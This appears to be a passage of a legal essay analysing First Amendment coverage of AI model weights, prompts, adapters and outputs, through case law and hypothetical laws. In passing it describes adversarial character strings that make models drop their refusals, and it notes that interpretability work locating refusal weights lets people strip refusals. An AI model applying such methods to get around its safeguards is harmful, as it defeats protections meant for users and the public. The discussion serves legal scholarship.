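Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, groups weights with object code, on the non-speech side of a line that he admits is unclear. In the encryption cases, cryptographers sent each other source code because they could read it and learn from it, whereas people share weights so that computers can run them. To show the difference, he prints the source code of a toy neural network and then its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by reading, and a real model has billions of them.

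One could reply that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, such as seismograph readings, even though a reader can learn very little from the raw numbers. Rozenshtein answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, not as a description of the world.

In the Lawfare essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that nobody writes weights either, because a training process produces them. They argue that publishing weights fails the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that viewers be likely to understand it. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classifies sharing weights as conduct.

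The weakest part of this case is the requirement that speech convey a particular message. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that such a requirement would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings, which the First Amendment plainly protects. The argument from use is stronger, because people look at Pollock's paintings but almost never at weights.

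Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would itself carry a message. Restricting weights might interfere with the rights of people who want to use the model, just as banning a video game would violate players' rights even if its object code is not speech.

### Language models as pure speech

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) replies that nobody can read the marks on a CD or the pulses in an optical fibre either, yet both can carry speech. He distinguishes the algorithms that perform a model's calculations from the weights, which are data. For a language model, those data represent text that people wrote and developers selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court described a social-media company's choices about what to show in a feed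 as expression, even though algorithms apply them. Paradis concludes that a language model is a curated compilation of speech, and that laws on its size, development or distribution should face strict scrutiny.

The comparison with a CD is only partly convincing. A CD plays the recording its maker chose, while a model can produce arguments for either side of a question depending on the prompt. Paradis's example of a model trained only on Fox News transcripts is better, because that model would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC's, and its developer would have chosen an outlook that users could recognise. That reasoning fits a chatbot built to promote a political philosophy, such as the Chinese Communist Party's chatbot on Xi Jinping Thought, much better than it fits a model trained on a large part of the web. Paradis does not extend it to models of protein folding or the game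 of Go.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, makes a similar argument about a model's outputs. AI companies choose the training data, the training objectives and the topics a model will refuse, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed it. Barthold takes this as evidence that the public thinks outputs reflect a company's choices. He concedes that *Moody*'s discussion of editorial control was not strictly necessary to the Court's ruling, which makes it weaker as precedent.

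The editorial argument is also broad. Choosing 18 pictures to convey a style, as the maker of the yarn-art adapter did, is a kind of selection and arrangement, but so is choosing 20 photographs of a neighbour to train an adapter that makes fake nudes. If both adapters are covered, whether a law restricting them survives depends on how strictly courts review it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also separate algorithms from weights, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training code, because engineers write, read and discuss it and learn it in university courses, but probably does not protect weights, which resemble object code. Paradis would apply only intermediate scrutiny to laws on the algorithms, because algorithms are instructions, and reserve strict scrutiny for laws on the weights.

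Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts and foundations get no First Amendment protection even though the building also has expressive features. The comparison leaves out the difference between a building and its plans. A city can refuse to permit a tower, but it would have trouble forbidding an architect to publish the drawings. Weights are functional, as a building is, but anyone can copy them, as they could copy drawings.

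If Mark and Scher are right, a government could stop a developer from publishing weights much more easily than from publishing the method used to train them. Blocking only the weights would still keep a powerful model away from most people, because few can afford a large training run, but it would do little to restrict adapters, which anyone with a graphics card and the method can make.

### The rights of people who use a model

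Even if weights are not speech, restricting them may limit what people can say or read. This objection depends partly on whether the outputs are protected speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model answers a question. The model has no constitutional rights, its developer has never considered most of what it produces, and its user asked to get something new. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own.

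This fits a factual question better than it fits the knight picture. The person who wrote that prompt wanted a knight in shining armour on a transparent background, tried seeds until one produced a good picture, and sent it to a friend. The picture is at least partly that person's expression, even though the model generated every pixel. Salib allows narrow exceptions and accepts that people use models as tools for their own speech. Laws on such tools would normally face intermediate scrutiny.

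The Supreme Court has sometimes been stricter with laws that burden the tools used for speech. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which are not themselves speech, mainly because the tax singled out the press. A law that applied to language models but not to comparable software could face the same objection.

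Supporters of First Amendment coverage rely mostly on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the recipient asked for it. Dobson Santiago's student law-review article *The Listener's First Amendment* stresses Justice Brennan's point that the recipients had rights of their own, whatever rights the foreign senders had. A chatbot's user could make the same claim even though the chatbot has no rights. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* also argues that AI restrictions raise a First Amendment problem because they affect human speakers and listeners, and Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) concludes that many outputs are protected.

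Salib agrees that listeners have an interest, but thinks it justifies much weaker review. In his view, when the speaker has no First Amendment rights, the government needs only a legitimate and genuine reason to restrict the speech. That is hard to reconcile with *Lamont*, where the Court gave the recipients real protection.

A right to receive a model's answers does not automatically include a right to its weights. Rozenshtein points out that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. But a hosted service may refuse lawful requests, and the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can cut off hosted models overnight. Someone who wants help with a lawful but explicit novel, or who doesn't want a company to see the conversation, may have no good substitute for a copy of the weights. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court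 refused to hold a bookseller liable for an obscene book he might not have known about, because the threat of such liability would lead booksellers to stock fewer lawful books. A site that hosts thousands of adapters could make the same argument against strict liability.

Preston Byrne goes further, arguing that the user of a language model is both speaker and listener, so Congress probably cannot control how ordinary people use one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Byrne in his blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that courts would accept this. He also predicts that a government that could not restrict the use of a model would try to stop developers from training it or people from obtaining it. A broad victory for users could therefore lead to stricter controls on weights.

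### What courts have said about outputs

According to a summary by FIRE, a free-speech group, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case to raise the question. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief arguing that chatbot outputs can reflect the choices of developers and users, and that users have a right to receive those outputs.

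In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case, letting claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. *Garcia* therefore leaves open whether outputs are speech, although people sometimes cite it as a ruling that they are not.

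Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked, but did not answer, whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI model decides which posts to remove. According to Barthold, the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court have also relied on her opinion in social media cases. Barthold considers the test unworkable because nobody can say how much human choice is enough, and gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who did not know where all his paint would land.

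In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* under ordinary defamation law. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice, so the court applied a free-speech rule to a chatbot's output without deciding whether the output was speech.

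Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance. A federal case against OpenAI may provide some. The plaintiff, a widow, alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her response to the company's First Amendment defence.

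On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge against Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin man accused of generating abuse images with Stable Diffusion (Illinois State Bar Association, *U.S. v. Anderegg*, 2026). PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* says the panel was unanimous and that its ruling covers possession at home of generated images that do not depict a particular child. The judges found that the government was relying on reasons the Supreme Court had rejected in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), which predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. One judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance because the technology has changed (Mealey's,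 *7th Circuit*, 2026).

*Anderegg* supports the argument from users' rights, because the defendant had a constitutional defence for keeping the pictures even though a model had generated them. But as Techlicious notes, the ruling does not affect the charges of producing and distributing the images, so it gives little help to someone who supplies the model or adapter that made them.

### The Third Circuit's factors and *Junger*'s rule

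Two appeals courts have offered tests that a judge could apply to these files. Judge Krause's test, from the New Jersey gun-file case, requires publishers to show that their use of code communicates ideas, which the court decides using five factors, such as the code's audience and purpose. Under *Junger*, free-speech law covers source code in general, and the court considers the code's function only later.

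A one-line prompt is the easiest case. Anyone who reads "a brave knight in shining armor" can picture the knight without a computer. Posting the prompt on a forum is communication between people, so Krause's factors favour coverage. *Junger*'s reasoning applies even more easily, because English needs less explanation than C. The exception is a prompt that means nothing to a reader, such as the strings of seemingly random characters that researchers have found make models drop their refusals. On Krause's approach, such a string looks more like a key than a sentence, unless its publisher is explaining how the attack works. *Junger* might cover it as something specialists study, but it is not source code in any ordinary sense.

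Suppose the sender puts the prompt, the seed, the settings and the names of the model files into a small file that image software loads with one click. Nobody learns anything from the seed, which only makes the recipient's computer repeat a calculation, so Krause would ask the sender to show an expressive use. Hobbyists who study each other's settings could show one. The sender could also argue that, on matching hardware, the file delivers one particular picture, just as a JPEG does. Under *Junger*, the sender would probably not need to show an expressive use, because the file is a readable technical notation. Under either approach, if the picture is illegal, delivering it in this form should give the sender no extra protection.

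An adapter made for one forbidden use has a weak claim to protection under Krause's factors. No person can read it, its users load it into software, and its purpose is to change what a model produces. Its maker could point to the choice of training pictures, but that choice conveys little to anyone who receives only the file. How *Junger* applies is less clear, because the decision concerned source code and an adapter is closer to object code. If a court extended *Junger* to every file from which a specialist can learn something, free-speech law would cover the adapter, but the state could still rely on the adapter's function to justify a ban.

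Under Krause's approach, protection for a general model's weights would vary by release. A university that publishes a model with its training data and records, so that others can study how it learned, is communicating with researchers and has a stronger claim to protection than a company that publishes the same kind of file for customers to run. *Junger* again does not settle the issue because it covered a readable language.

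| Object | Third Circuit's factors | *Junger*'s rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt on a forum | Probably covered | Covered |
| Prompt with settings and seed, ready to load | Covered if the sender shows an expressive use | Probably covered |
| Adapter made for one forbidden use | Probably not covered | Uncertain, since it is not source code |
| A general model's weights | Depends on the release and the evidence | Uncertain, since they are not source code |

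The approaches differ most clearly on ready-to-load files, because only Krause's would make the sender prove first that people use the file to communicate. Krause's approach would also require this proof for the Python code that trains an adapter, whereas *Junger* covers that code because it is source code, even if the author posts it without explanation.

### Weights that researchers can partly read

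The case against free-speech coverage for weights relies heavily on the claim that people can't read them, but that claim is becoming less true. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns inside one of the company's Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have edited a model's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

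These experiments also weaken the claim that no human writes weights. An engineer who edits particular weights to change a particular fact in the model has written a small part of it. If the engineer publishes the edited weights with notes so that colleagues can examine the change, the release resembles Bernstein's publication of his encryption program and would probably satisfy Krause.

Interpretability research adds much less to the free-speech case for an ordinary release of model weights. Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger* implies that a device does not become speech because an expert can understand it, just as a padlock does not become speech because a locksmith understands it completely. Most people who download a model want to run it, and better interpretability tools will not change that. The Anthropic results also come from activity inside a running model, so they do not show that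 anyone can understand a weights file by reading it.

The research could even help a government at the next stage. People who find which numbers make a model refuse can use that knowledge to remove the refusals. The government could then argue more precisely that it restricts a file because of what certain numbers do.

### Content neutrality

Suppose courts hold that free-speech law covers all these files, and consider three hypothetical laws. One state makes it a crime to publish a named prompt that gets open-weight models to write working ransomware. Another bans supplying adapters made to produce sexual images of children. Congress requires a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

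The prompt ban is almost certainly content-based. An official has to read a text to know whether it is banned, and a newspaper that printed the prompt in an article about security would break the law even if it never ran the prompt. The state could make the argument that won the DeCSS case, that it objects to what a computer does with the text. But that argument is weaker for an English sentence than for a finished program, and *Reed* may rule it out.

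The adapter ban depends on the subject of the pictures, which also suggests strict scrutiny. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives the state an argument for a milder test. The case concerned a Texas law that requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three, even though the law applies to sites based on their content. The majority reasoned that a state may keep minors away from this material and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny.

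A state could similarly argue that it is targeting unprotected pictures, and that any effect on protected ones is incidental. This argument is strongest if the law covers only adapters made to produce obscene images or images of identifiable children. It is weak for pictures of imaginary children that are not obscene, because *Ashcroft* protects them. A ban is also a heavier burden than the Texas age check, because adults in Texas can see everything on a website once they prove their age, but nobody could lawfully obtain a banned adapter.

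The licensing law looks content-neutral because it depends on the amount of computing. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) supports that view. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law on TikTok's ownership because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users, a goal unrelated to what those users posted. The government also worried that China would manipulate the videos people saw. The Court did not decide whether that second reason was content-neutral, because it thought Congress would have passed the law just to protect the data.

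The government should therefore be careful about its reasons for refusing a licence. Refusing one because a model can break into computers by itself regulates what the model does, while refusing one because the model produces instructions for growing a virus is closer to objecting to the information in its output. Mark and Scher expect that safety tests for biological weapons will have to examine text, and warn that a court might treat those tests as content-based. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny even without such tests, because he considers a law on a language model's size to be a law on pure speech.

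### Tailoring

The prompt ban would probably fail strict scrutiny. The state has a compelling interest in preventing ransomware, but banning only the exact text would achieve almost nothing because anyone can reword the prompt. If the law covered every prompt with a similar effect, people could not tell whether a prompt was illegal until they tried it on a model. The state would also have to publish the banned prompt to tell people what they may not publish. Punishing people who supply a prompt intending to help an attacker would restrict less speech and do more good.

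The adapter ban is much better tailored. It doesn't touch general models or adapters for lawful pornography, and it targets files whose makers have shown their intent. For images of real children, it might survive even strict scrutiny, because the pictures injure an identifiable person and police can rarely observe someone generating them at home. *Stanley* is not much of an obstacle to a ban on supply, because in *United States v. Reidel* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to distribute it. A ban on *possessing* the adapter would be harder to defend after *Anderegg*, at least if the adapter produced only images of imaginary children.

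The licensing law would benefit from *TikTok*, where the Court gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about national security. A developer who was refused a licence could still offer the model as a hosted service and publish research about it. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have restricted some releases of weights. They compared it to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

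But *TikTok* concerned a named company under a foreign adversary's control, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The government would need separate evidence to justify requiring a licence for every large model, including those from American universities. This would be particularly difficult if an equally capable model was already available for download. The computing threshold could also cover a harmless model that took a lot of computing to train.

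If strict scrutiny applied instead, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert help, even training in resolving disputes peacefully, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The decision shows that the government can sometimes act on a predicted harm. However, the ban covered help to particular groups or in coordination with them. The Court noted that people remained free to speak independently, and a developer who publishes weights to the whole world is not coordinating with anyone.

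### Prior restraint

Only the licensing law is a prior restraint, though a court order not to publish a prompt or an adapter would be one too. The government's best argument for requiring a licence is that nobody can undo publication, an argument used in the hydrogen bomb and gun-file cases.

Mark and Scher think a direct order against publication would need proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. For a licensing system, they list four safeguards, drawing on decisions such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films. Officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, the applicant must have access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

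They add that a content-neutral system can do without these safeguards, which slightly overstates the rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a permit system for park events from *Freedman*'s procedures, but still required adequate standards and effective court review. A law that gave officials 60 days to test a model against published criteria, with a quick appeal to a judge, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline would not be a good template because it contained neither criteria nor a deadline.

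### Overbreadth

The overbreadth argument failed in Arthur's bomb-making case, but it sometimes succeeds. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against harmful social-media features, partly because it was overbroad. The law restricted a "substantial amount of protected speech" compared with its legitimate uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

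The prompt ban forbids only one text, but many of the people who publish that text may be journalists, teachers or security researchers. If the ban does not require criminal intent, a large share of its applications could be unconstitutional. Requiring criminal intent would remove most of the problem.

The adapter ban would affect fewer innocent people. The main difficulty would be with adapters that can produce both lawful and unlawful pictures, since Britain's wording probably covers them. An American legislature could reduce the risk by banning only adapters made primarily for unprotected images and by exempting people who supply them to police or authorised testers. Courts can also read an ambiguous law narrowly instead of striking it down, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen*.

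Challenging the whole licensing law would be difficult even if courts accepted that some releases of weights are speech. *Moody* requires judges to consider the full range of a law's applications before striking it down, and here that would include university releases, commercial products and models that find security flaws. Under Krause's approach, a challenger would also have to show which of those releases communicate ideas. A university refused permission to publish one well-documented model would have an easier task, because it could ask the court to decide only whether the government may stop that release.
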